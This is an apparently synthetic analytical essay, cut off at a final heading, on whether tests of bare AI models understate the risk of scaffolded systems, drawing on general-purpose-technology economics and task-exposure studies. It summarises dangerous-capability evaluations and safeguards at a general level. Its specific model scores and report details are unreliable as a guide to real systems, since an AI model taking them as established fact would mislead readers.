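# Do capability evaluations of bare AI models underestimate the risk of the systems built on them? The argument from general-purpose technologies

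## The claim, its terms and its five premises

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations before the release of a new language model, partly to learn whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into computer networks. The results depend heavily on the tools the model has during the test. A language model on its own produces text in reply to text, but with a command line, web access and somewhere to keep notes, it can work on a problem for hours.

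Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the models' tests and safeguards, gives an example of how much tools can change a model's score. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% on Chartography, a set of 100 tasks that involve reading specialised charts, when it worked from the image alone. It scored 86.2% when it also had an isolated computer for running programs and a tool for cropping the image. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, scored 29.6% without tools and 83.0% with them, so the weaker model with tools did about twice as well as the stronger one without. Some work does not fit a question-and-answer format. FrontierSWE v2 is a set of 34 very long engineering and research tasks, such as translating a large physics program into another programming language, and the strongest models often spend close to 20 hours on each.

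Tests of models on their own may understate the danger of what people later build with them. One version of this concern borrows from economics the idea of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, which brings most of its benefits through later inventions in the many sectors that use it. If language models are like this, a test at release comes before most of the inventions that make them useful to criminals and everyone else.

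### From base model to deployed risk

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. A base model has had only pretraining. It continues whatever passage it receives, so it may or may not answer a question. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and act as an assistant. A bare model is the fully trained model answering prompts without tools, an action loop or added software.

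Developers have already put much work into a bare model after pretraining, which distinguishes it from a base model. People often confuse the two because the names are similar and both suggest a model with nothing added. The argument here is only about what people can add to the finished bare model.

A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop of actions. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list what scaffolds typically manage: access to a terminal, file editing, search or other models; what to keep in the model's limited working context, what to compress and what to put in longer-term storage; the prompts; and documents of ready-made instructions for particular skills. A scaffold is one kind of complement, meaning anything added to a model that makes it more useful for a task. Other complements include data, laboratory equipment,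 a user's expertise and a reorganised workplace.

A system is a model together with its scaffold, tools, safeguards and users. Two quite different systems can share one model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

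Deployed risk is the expected harm from a model as people use it, given their tools, their aims and the defences they meet. A more capable model does not necessarily pose a higher deployed risk. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but rates the resulting catastrophic risk as low, though not negligible, because the model is protected by classifiers that block dangerous exchanges in real time, limits on who can get exemptions, and security against theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

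Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques. Testers can write prompts that push the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate many answers and pick the best, put the model in a scaffold, or have several copies criticise each other's work. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance measured in a test and the best performance that available methods could get from the same model.

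One case shows how large the gap can be. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long obsolete, exploited 5% of one class of software vulnerability in the original run of a security benchmark. Another team, Project Naptime, then built a new scaffold for the same model, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Anyone who took the first result as a measure of the model itself would have been misled.

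### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

The quickest kind of evaluation is a written exam. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how testers put hundreds of questions to a model and a program scores the answers. Evaluations for dangerous capabilities often include such exams, but they start with a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and what currently stops them.

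Anthropic uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. The first, CB-1, is that a model could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use an existing weapon. The second, CB-2, is that it could stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Nobody can test either directly, so evaluators choose proxy tasks and set in advance the score they will consider notable. On two long tasks on planning how to acquire a pathogen, the notable score was 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images, human experts averaged 0.221 and the model scored 0.58. Biologists who tried to plan an attack with its help also rated that help on a scale from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time.

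A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will do badly on a pathogen test even if it could answer the questions. For many of these tests, Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse.

Developers use the results to decide on release and safeguards. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may cross the CB-1 threshold and applied the corresponding protections. It judged that the model does not cross CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch, but it still restricted access to some advanced biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI treats the three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, with safeguards to match. None of the three reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

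When a model completes a task, we know it can do at least that much. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since another prompt, more training or a better scaffold might have brought success. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Developers do sometimes speak of upper bounds, though. In its August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to find upper bounds, and safety tests at the lowest settings, where most usage occurs. Maximum effort is clearly the right choice for a test of danger, but effort is only one of many factors that affect what a model can do.

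Sometimes an evaluator has no tasks hard enough to find a model's limits. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound, but could not get one. It still thought the model probably could not automate multi-week research projects fully and reliably, based on past trends, the errors it saw and some information from Anthropic. Five months later, METR's (2026) summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, primarily because of strong performance on one research task and what Anthropic told METR in a questionnaire and an interview. So a low score rarely decides anything alone, and an error in the score does not necessarily lead to an error in the decision.

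### What counts as an undercount

An undercount, in the sense that matters here, is a score below what users of the model can reach, in a consistent direction, by enough to change a decision. Some notation helps to keep the parts separate:

s = u − g + e

Here s is the test score, u is the performance users can reach on the same tasks with the complements they can get, g is the steady shortfall from testing without those complements, and e is noise, which averages out to zero over many tests. T is the level at which the evaluators' decision would change. An undercount occurs when g is reliably above zero and large enough that s falls below T while u does not.

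The noise in a score can be large. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from scientific research, Anthropic reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points, even after 700 or more attempts per model. It measured Opus 5 at 29.0% and Claude Fable 5 at 24.7%. The public leaderboard lists them at 30.0% and 21.4%, one higher and one lower, as one would expect from chance. Most of this uncertainty comes from the selection of tasks, because a given model solves two-thirds of them either nearly always or nearly never. Adding tasks would make the score more precise but would not affect g, because the new tasks would leave out the same tools.

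Small differences between conditions may also be noise. On ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them over four runs, a difference of five correct answers out of 196. The 44-point difference on Chartography is far too large to be chance, but no safety decision depends on reading charts.

The effect of an underestimate depends on both its size and how close the model is to the threshold. Mythos 5.1 passed the first of the two pathogen-planning tasks by a hundredth, so a slightly worse set-up would have made it fail. On the virology questions it scored more than twice the expert average, so even a large shortfall would have left it above that average. A lower score on either test would have changed little in practice, because Anthropic had already chosen to treat earlier, less capable models as having CB-1 capabilities.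 An underestimate is harmful when a model is approaching a threshold that developers still believe it has not reached, as with CB-2.

An undercount is easy to confuse with an elicitation gap. The elicitation gap compares a test result with what the best available methods can get from a model, while an undercount compares it with what users can get. An amateur may get nowhere near the best methods, so a test can have a wide elicitation gap and still fairly describe what that person can do with the model. A well-funded state team, however, might do better than the evaluators' own best effort.

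The other is obsolescence. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap between the tested models and the best public model of the time was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By the same measure, Claude Opus 4.5 is only about 8 points ahead of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because the index compares only models, the median gap reflects the use of older or cheaper models and does not measure the effect of missing tools. A more relevant finding is that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that about half of all abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. Readers can therefore easily mistake a result from one configuration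 for a limit on the technology.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for an undercount runs as follows.

1. Language models are a general-purpose technology, whose usefulness depends on complements.
2. This dependence holds for capability, and not only for economic value.
3. People who could cause harm obtain the complements.
4. Evaluations leave the complements out.
5. No opposite error of similar size cancels the undercount.

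Therefore, capability evaluations of bare models underestimate the deployed risk of the systems that people build on them.

The argument needs premise 1 because measurements of what tools do to a score cover only the tasks and software tested. A gap between scores with and without tools on Chartography gives little reason to expect a similar gap in virology or fraud. It also gives no reason to expect the gap to widen after release, as people invent new software. The claim about general-purpose technologies is supposed to supply both reasons. The benchmark results alone are mixed, with large gaps on some benchmarks and hardly any on others, such as ArXivMath.

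Premise 2 prevents confusion between two meanings of "useful", economically valuable and capable. Suppose an insurer reorganises its claims department around a language model and doubles its profits. The model may be doing only what it could do on its first day, but more often and where it adds more value. In that case, its economic value has risen without any gain in capability. Evidence about productivity or revenue therefore can't support a conclusion about dangerous capability unless something connects economic value to capability.

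Deployed risk also depends on who can get the complements. Barnett and Thiergart note that for misuse, evaluators need only consider what humans can draw out of a system, and AISI observes that malicious actors differ widely in technical skill, expertise and computing power. If the complement that matters is a well-equipped laboratory, most would-be poisoners do not have one, and capability could rise a lot with little change in deployed risk. Free software is much easier to get, and where a developer has published a model's weights and cannot take them back, attackers can keep using the model as the software improves. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises the possibility that scaffolds might improve radically and make such models much more dangerous. It adds that a developer probably cannot simulate an adversary that represents the entire machine-learning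 research community.

Even if all of this is true, evaluations could still be accurate if evaluators tested with complements as good as the attackers', so the argument also needs premise 4. The strong version of this premise is that evaluators test only bare models. That is false of at least some tests, since participants in Anthropic's biological exercises generally had web search and research tools. The weak version is only that evaluations leave out complements that arrive later. This could be true of even the most careful evaluator's tests, and official rules on elicitation have to account for it.

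Finally, the conclusion is about the net error, and tests can also overestimate risk. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic says the automatic scoring may reject some approaches that would work and pass some designs that would not yield a functioning virus. Testing a version without refusals also pushes the estimate up if the public can reach only the version with safeguards. Suppose that missing tools lower a score by 20 points and lenient grading raises it by 20. The score would then be right by accident, even with premises 1 to 4 all true. Premise 5 is therefore a claim about the relative sizes of the upward and downward errors, which a list of the ways tests go wrong cannot establish.

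## Innovational complementarity in the economics of general-purpose technologies

Premise 1 takes its central term from economics. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) argued that a few technologies drive growth across whole eras. The steam engine and the electric motor may have done so in the past, and semiconductors may have been doing so when they wrote. Their working paper became a journal article in 1995, and economists have debated the idea since.

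Bresnahan and Trajtenberg define a general-purpose technology by three features. It is pervasive, meaning that many sectors use it as an input, and it has a lot of room for technical improvement. It also has innovational complementarities, which means that improving the core technology makes research and development more productive in the sectors that use it. Semiconductors fit this description. The first transistors went into hearing aids, then radios, and later televisions and computers. An integrated circuit held a handful of components in the early 1960s and a million by the early 1990s. Better chips gradually changed cars and aircraft, and made possible new products such as the personal computer and the CT scanner.

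A technology has innovational complementarity when it raises the return on its users' own innovation. A cheaper fuel lowers a factory's costs but may give its engineers nothing new to invent. Electric motors saved some energy, but they also let engineers lay out factories in new ways, which raised the return on money spent on factory design.

### A model with two kinds of inventor

In the model, one sector makes the core technology and many application sectors buy it. The core producer chooses its quality, z. Each application sector chooses the level of its own technology, T. For microprocessors, z would include the number of transistors and the clock speed, while T would include the effective speed of the personal computers that contain them. An application sector gains

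π(w, z, T) − C(T)

where w is the price of the core technology, π is the sector's gross payoff, and C(T) is what it must spend on research to reach T. The sector takes z as given and raises T until a little more research would cost as much as it brings in.

The crucial assumption is

∂²π/∂z∂T ≥ 0

with strict inequality whenever the sector buys any of the core technology. The term ∂π/∂T is the payoff from a little more downstream invention. The condition means that this payoff goes up, or at least does not go down, as the core technology improves. Since the order of differentiation makes no difference, it also works in the other direction: an improvement in the core is worth more to a sector that has already invented more around it.

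When z rises, each application sector has a reason to invent more. This increases the sectors' demand for the core technology, which gives its producer a reason to improve it again. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this a "dual inducement mechanism". The effect of the sectors' inventions on the producer also depends on the assumption that complementarity in the sectors' payoffs carries over to their demand for the core technology. A better core technology also attracts sectors that previously had no profitable use for it.

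An invented example gives a feel for the sizes. Let the value to one application sector, after its research costs, be

V = zT − T²/2

The cross-partial derivative ∂²V/∂z∂T is 1, so the sector's inventions and the core technology are complements. The best T satisfies z − T = 0, so it equals z.

| Core quality z | Downstream invention T | Value V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (best choice) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 (not yet adjusted) | 1.5 |
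| 2 | 2 (best choice) | 2 |
| 2 | 0 (nothing added) | 0 |

When z doubles from 1 to 2, value rises at once from 0.5 to 1.5, although the sector has invented nothing new. It reaches 2 only when T has caught up, so a third of the total gain comes from later invention. Users who do nothing after the improvement lose that share. In this example, the share grows with the size of the improvement. If z goes from 1 to 4, value rises to 3.5 immediately and to 8 in the end, and later invention accounts for 60% of the gain. If z improves by only 10%, later invention accounts for less than 5%.

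When T is zero, the value is zero no matter how good the core technology is, because the formula multiplies z by T. Complementarity does not require this. If the formula were z + zT − T²/2, the cross-partial derivative would still be 1, but the core technology would be worth z with nothing added. A technology can therefore have strong innovational complementarities and still be very useful on its own, and we can only find out how useful by measuring it.

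### Why separate firms innovate "too little, too late"

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg prove that, under their assumptions, if the core producer and its users only buy from and sell to each other, both sides invent less than would be best for them jointly. This happens because of two externalities, which are effects of a firm's choices on others that the firm has no incentive to consider.

The vertical externality is between the core producer and each user, and no single price gives both the right incentive to invent. If the producer charges only what a unit costs to make, users have the right incentive, but the producer earns nothing from its own research and has no reason to do any. If it charges more, it captures part of what the users' inventions bring in, and they invent less.

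The invented example can show how large the loss might be. Suppose that quality z costs its producer z³/3 in research, and that the producer and one user split the joint value zT equally. The total value is largest at z = 1 and T = 1. Acting separately, the user sets T = z/2 and the producer sets z² = T/2, so z = 0.25 and T = 0.125. The total value is then about a ninth of its maximum, and no other way of splitting zT would raise z above 0.25. Both can also stay at zero, since neither gains by inventing alone. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model likewise tends to have several equilibria, and their result holds even for the best of them.

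The horizontal externality is among the application sectors. When one sector advances, the core producer finds it worthwhile to raise z, which benefits every other user. The others don't pay the sector that advanced, so it innovates too little. A big customer with demanding needs can help. People often claim that the US Defense Department's purchases "built" much of American microelectronics in the 1950s and 1960s. The department was willing to pay for components well beyond what anyone could then make, and it took on part of the risk by assuring suppliers of orders. The telephone company Bell and the computer maker IBM had a similar effect as private buyers.

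The proof relies on the assumption that, as quality improves, the core producer's profit rises by no more than the total value to its users. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg consider this more plausible than the reverse but allow that it could fail. In the 1992 abstract, they wrote that there "will be" too little innovation, too late, but in the abstract of the 1995 article, they wrote only that arm's-length dealing "may result in" this.

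The lateness comes from a second version of the model, in which the two sides take turns and each needs time to develop its next generation after the other has finished. Users who can foresee the next core technology can start early. At the time of the paper, computer makers expected Intel's 586 processor in late 1992, with 2 million transistors and at least twice the performance of the 486, so they could do some of their design work in advance. For the rest, they had to test the chip itself in various configurations. The harder it is for each side to forecast the other, the smaller the steps both take and the lower the level at which they eventually settle. In the extreme case, each side plans as though the other will never improve.

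Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected complementarity to be strongest early in a technology's era and to weaken later. They derived an equation that could in principle be used to test this, but did not estimate it. Their paper therefore explains what follows if complementarity is strong, but does not measure how strong it is in any industry.

### Sowing, reaping and the electric motor

If users need years to develop the inventions that complement a new technology, its arrival may at first do little for the economy, or even harm it. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg 1994) builds a growth model on this idea. Each new general-purpose technology leads firms to invest in complementary inputs, and it benefits the economy only once enough of them exist. During the sowing phase, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall, partly because people are working on inputs that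 do not yet produce anything. Growth then picks up in the reaping phase. The follow-up, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg 1996), lets sectors adopt the technology at different times, which produces a series of these two-phase cycles, ending in a period of sustained growth.

The best-known historical case is electric power in factories. In a typical American factory of the early 1880s, one water wheel or steam engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

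Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) describes three stages of what followed. At first, owners put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. One motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Factories then adopted group drive, in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Finally, unit drive gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

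Devine's figures show how long the motors took to raise productivity. The two productivity columns are indexes for American manufacturing, with 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
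| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 motors supplied more than half the power, but output per unit of capital had fallen in every decade shown. Over the next ten years, output per unit of capital rose by about half, and output per hour rose by more than 70%. Motor capacity had grown more than thirtyfold between 1899 and 1919 without a similar rise in productivity, so growth in capacity alone can't explain why productivity rose when it did.

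*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes the delay in productivity gains from electrification to the need to redesign factories around the motor. With unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor, engineers could arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them. Buildings could be lighter and have a single storey because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, and one department could make changes without stopping the rest. But owners had little reason to scrap factories that still worked, and before the 1920s many simply added motors to their existing equipment. Electricity from regional utilities also became much cheaper only after about 1914. When investment picked up in the 1920s, firms built new plants that could use the motors properly. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major manufacturing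 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Electricity was one of several possible common causes of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better. Ford's assembly methods were also spreading. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of these developments and do not try to isolate electricity's share. The episode is therefore quite a poor measure of innovational complementarity, but it is much better evidence for the mechanism, because we can see what engineers had to redesign and why they waited.

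The delay also varied between countries. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones did. David and Wright think a country that adopts a technology later can avoid many of the pioneers' mistakes. In Japan, small electric motors let workshops that had never had steam engines mechanise, and by 1930 the change to electric power was more complete there than in the United States. So the American lag of about forty years was partly a result of going first.

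### Computers and the productivity J-curve

Economists returned to the electric motor in the late 1980s because computers seemed to be adding so little to growth. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, grew by 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966 but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000).

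Some economists blamed bad statistics, and others thought that enthusiasts had oversold computers. David argued that the economy was in the middle of a long transition, as it had been with electricity. A new general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, property law, regulation and habits of mind, and putting these in place usually takes "decades, rather than years". David did not think success was guaranteed, because firms can spend heavily on dead ends and the gains may never outweigh the disruption.

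Users do much of this work themselves. Firms that adopt a technology invent the products, business models and ways of working that make it profitable, which economists call co-invention. Wladawsky-Berger (2019), in *the economic impact of historically transformative technologies*, summarises how Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson fit co-invention into a theory of the "productivity J-curve". In their theory, a technology first goes through an investment phase, in which firms redesign their processes, co-invent and retrain workers, and then a harvesting phase. The more transformative the technology, the longer it takes to reach the harvesting phase.

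The J-curve is largely a theory of mismeasurement. When a firm spends a year reorganising its warehouse around new software, national statistics record the wages but mostly don't count the new way of working as output. Measured productivity is therefore lower than actual productivity. Later the reorganised warehouse delivers more, and because the earlier investment went unrecorded, measured productivity growth is higher than actual growth. The measured curve dips and then climbs, like the letter J. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's sowing phase, by contrast, the economy really does grow more slowly. A dip in the statistics is consistent with both accounts, but it does not directly measure what the technology can do in either.

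Jovanovic and Rousseau compared the eras of electricity and information technology, judged them similar, and expected growth to pick up in the first half of the twenty-first century. The economist Robert Gordon disagreed, arguing that information technology did not measure up to electricity and would not bring such good results. The analogy with electricity can't settle this disagreement, because they disagree about how far the analogy holds.

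### Disputes over the category

Economists have also disagreed about which technologies count as general-purpose. In the 1990s, Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw proposed a long list that ran from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and included ways of organising work, such as mass production. David and Wright worried that the concept was "getting out of hand", since history might not be long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suggested that some of the items were parts of larger breakthroughs.

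Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey later defended a broad list of six characteristics in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. A general-purpose technology works together with the technologies that support it, makes many others possible, and helps to bring about some that transform society. It also has no close substitutes, has uses across much of the economy, and starts out crude and evolves. They deliberately leave out any effect on economic growth. Jovanovic and Rousseau had included a "protracted aggregate impact" in their definition, but requiring a large effect by definition makes it impossible to ask when general-purpose technologies have large effects and when they don't. Bekar and colleagues think lasers meet all six conditions, yet lasers fitted easily into the existing economy and caused no great disruption.

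Bekar and colleagues point out that the early models in the style of Helpman and Trajtenberg produce a slowdown because of plainly untrue assumptions, namely that only one general-purpose technology exists at a time, and that everyone recognises it on arrival and can predict its value over its whole life. Carlaw and Lipsey's 2011 model allows several to overlap and makes their future uncertain. In its simulations, slowdowns and surges occur only in some circumstances. The historical record is also mixed. Railways and biotechnology, for example, had no clear slowdown followed by a surge. A general-purpose technology can therefore take a long time to pay off, but knowing that a technology is general-purpose is not enough to predict such a delay.

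The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. The cotton gin had a single purpose and arguably large effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses and hardly matters to productivity. Field also asks whether the histories of steam, electricity and computers have enough in common to be treated as one kind of thing. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails their test because it has many close substitutes, and that the category never had to include every important invention. They compare it to "monopoly" or "oligopoly", which group together very different firms because the grouping helps with some questions. That seems a reasonable defence of the concept for theorists, but Field's point still counts against predicting one technology's future from another's past. It is a weaker objection to innovational complementarity, because a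 historian can reject the category and still accept that electric motors made it worthwhile to redesign factories.

Moser and Nicholas made a more empirical challenge in 2004, using patents. If electricity was a general-purpose technology, inventors in many industries should have cited electrical patents. They found that electrical patents were unusually original but scored lower for generality than some others, such as chemical patents, and received fewer later citations. They concluded that electricity did not meet the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology.

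Bekar and colleagues raise a good objection to the study's patent data. A patent for a washing machine or a radio does not usually cite electricity as something it depends on. Much of the redesign of factories around unit drive was never patented, and the study left out computers and communications for lack of data. Patent citations would therefore miss most of the complementarity that matters in this case.

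Their argument about method is less convincing. They hold that evidence can prove that something is a general-purpose technology but usually can't prove that it isn't, because further research might always find the missing characteristics. They concede that the claim becomes dubious if nobody can find evidence for all six. Still, their standard makes the label easy to apply and very hard to remove, so the label alone doesn't establish much.

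General-purpose technologies are also hard to identify early. Bekar and colleagues judge that the electronic computer clearly was not one in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, but that no one can say exactly when it became one. Some candidates never qualify. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential, but engineers have not made them efficient enough for wide use. Anyone who classifies language models as a general-purpose technology today has only a few years of downstream invention to judge from.

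## How far language models depend on added software: the exposure study

In early 2023, ChatGPT was a few months old and people had built very little around language models, so economists who wanted to know how much the models depended on complements had to ask people to imagine them. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) examined the tasks that make up work in the American economy. They asked which tasks a language model could speed up alone, and which it could speed up only with software that somebody would first have to write. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, whose models they were rating. The title uses "GPT" to mean both those models and "general-purpose technology".

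### How raters labelled a task

The study took its list of work from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The list contains 19,265 tasks, each tied to one occupation, and 2,087 broader work activities that recur across occupations. The study counts a task as "exposed" if a model would let a worker of average skill do it in half the time or less, with no difference in quality that the recipient could detect. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They wanted one that raters could apply easily, and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to be smaller than estimated.

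Raters chose between these labels:

- E0: the model does not halve the time, and neither would software built on it.
- E1: the model alone halves the time, through a plain chat window.
- E2: the model alone does not, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would.

Another label, E3, covered tasks that need image tools, and the analysis merged it with E2. Raters had to picture a bare model that was very limited by today's standards. It could take in 2,000 words at a time, had no information from the past year and could not process images.

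In one of its worked examples, the rubric labels a task of computer research scientists, applying theoretical expertise to create new technology, as E1 because the model has learned the theory in training and the user can describe the problem in text. Booking a restaurant table is E2 because someone could build software that lets the model use an existing booking service. Prescribing antihistamines is also E2. The model can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, but a doctor still has to decide.

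These examples suggest some caution about the labels. A chatbot of early 2023 is unlikely to have halved the time a scientist needs to invent something. In the antihistamine example, the missing complement is a doctor's judgement, and the rubric names no software that would supply it, so E2 covers more than missing software.

Each occupation then gets three scores. α is the share of its tasks labelled E1. β = E1 + 0.5·E2 gives half credit to E2 tasks, which need something beyond the model itself. ζ is the share labelled E1 or E2. If a job has ten tasks, with two labelled E1, three E2 and five E0, then α is 20%, β is 35% and ζ is 50%.

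### The results

Eloundou and colleagues themselves labelled the activities that were obviously physical. Contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the other activities and some of the individual tasks. An early version of GPT-4 separately rated every task, and its ratings were close to the human ones when averaged over all tasks.

| Share of tasks exposed | Human raters | GPT-4 |
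|---|---|---|
| α (model alone) | 15% | 14% |
| β (half credit for added software) | 31% | 35% |
| ζ (full credit for added software) | 47% | 56% |

By these ratings, added software multiplies the number of exposed tasks by three or four. In the version published in Science in 2024, also called *GPTs are GPTs*, about 1.8% of jobs could have over half their tasks affected by models with simple interfaces, and just over 46% once current and likely future software is included. Most of this 26-fold rise comes from the cut-off at half. When the average occupation goes from 14% of its tasks exposed to 46%, many occupations cross the cut-off together. The threefold or fourfold figure is therefore the better guide to how much software adds.

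Some occupations depended on added software much more than others. Human raters thought the model alone could speed up 76.5% of the tasks of interpreters and translators, and software added only about 12 percentage points. For the group of jobs that need the most preparation, such as pharmacist, lawyer and astronomer, GPT-4's ratings put exposure at 13% for the model alone and 76% with software. For 34 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, neither the model nor software built on it helped with any task. Jobs that rely more on scientific skill also had lower exposure when other skills were held equal, even with full credit for software. The study therefore gives no reason to think that the average multiplier applies to laboratory science, the field that matters most for biological weapons.

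Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues (2025), in *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms*, applied the scores to companies by combining them with counts of each firm's employees by occupation. Across 7,894 listed American firms, the average firm had about 17% of its tasks exposed to the model alone, 47% when tasks that need added software counted as half, and 77% when they counted in full. Exposure varied more with the assumption about software than with the choice of firm. The study doesn't add independent evidence, since all of these percentages depend on the original labels.

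### How much weight the labels can bear

An E2 label records a rater's opinion that somebody could build useful software. Nobody built the software or timed a worker using it. The raters knew language models well but mostly did not do the jobs in question, and they often labelled an activity without knowing which occupation it belonged to. For example, casino cashiers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but the cashiers do so in person.

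The two sets of raters agreed much better on whether a task was exposed at all than on whether it needed software. On ζ, they gave the same answer for 82.1% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.65. On α, they agreed on 80.8%, but the correlation was only 0.22. Since each labelled about 85% of tasks as not E1, they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. This implies that both chose E1 for only about 5% of all tasks, or about a fifth of the tasks that at least one of them labelled E1. Their averages for α match almost exactly, even though they mostly gave the E1 label to different tasks. The study is therefore quite good evidence that the raters saw a large role for software, but poor evidence about which tasks need it.

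Newer models have made the ratings look even less stable. Yin, Vu and Persico, in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three newer models the same rubric and tasks and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, an article by one of these researchers in IZA World of Labor, reports that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ran from 14% to 51%, depending on whether the rater was GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 or Claude 4.5. "Direct" exposure is α, on which the original raters also disagreed.

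A different rubric can produce scores that vary less between models. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three models score nearly 18,000 tasks and got averages of 29.2, 29.8 and 33.6. Its scores correlate at about 0.91 with β from the 2023 study, but only at between 0.38 and 0.43 when physical tasks are excluded. Much of the agreement therefore reflects the fact that language models cannot do physical work, and it provides little evidence about how far office work depends on software.

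### Predicted exposure and observed use

In March 2026 Anthropic compared the 2023 labels with records of what people used Claude for. Tasks labelled E1 accounted for 68% of use and tasks labelled E0 for 3%, which leaves about 29% for E2. There are about three times as many E2 tasks as E1 tasks, so the average E1 task accounted for roughly seven times as much use as the average E2 task. One would expect this difference if E2 tasks still lacked the software they need.

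The difference in use between E1 and E2 tasks is small when tasks are counted instead of conversations. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) matched the 2023 labels to Anthropic's data on work use, which include a task only if it appears at least 100 times. Its figures imply that about 19% of E1 tasks and 15% of E2 tasks meet that threshold. Given one task with recorded use and one without, both rated as exposed in 2023, the labels would rank them correctly only 54% of the time, counting ties as half correct. The heavy use of E1 tasks probably comes from a few very common ones, such as writing code. People were already using Claude for a fair number of tasks that supposedly needed added software, either because that software had since arrived or because the model had never needed it.

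Observed use was also far below predicted exposure. In computing and mathematical jobs, the 2023 ratings put 94% of tasks within reach of a model, with or without added software, but Anthropic's usage data covered only 33%. The ratings mark "authorize drug refills" as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Legal limits, the need for human checking, missing software and overestimation by the raters could each explain such a gap. Anthropic's records also miss what people do with other companies' models. The gap therefore does not measure the effect of missing complements.

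### What newer models do alone

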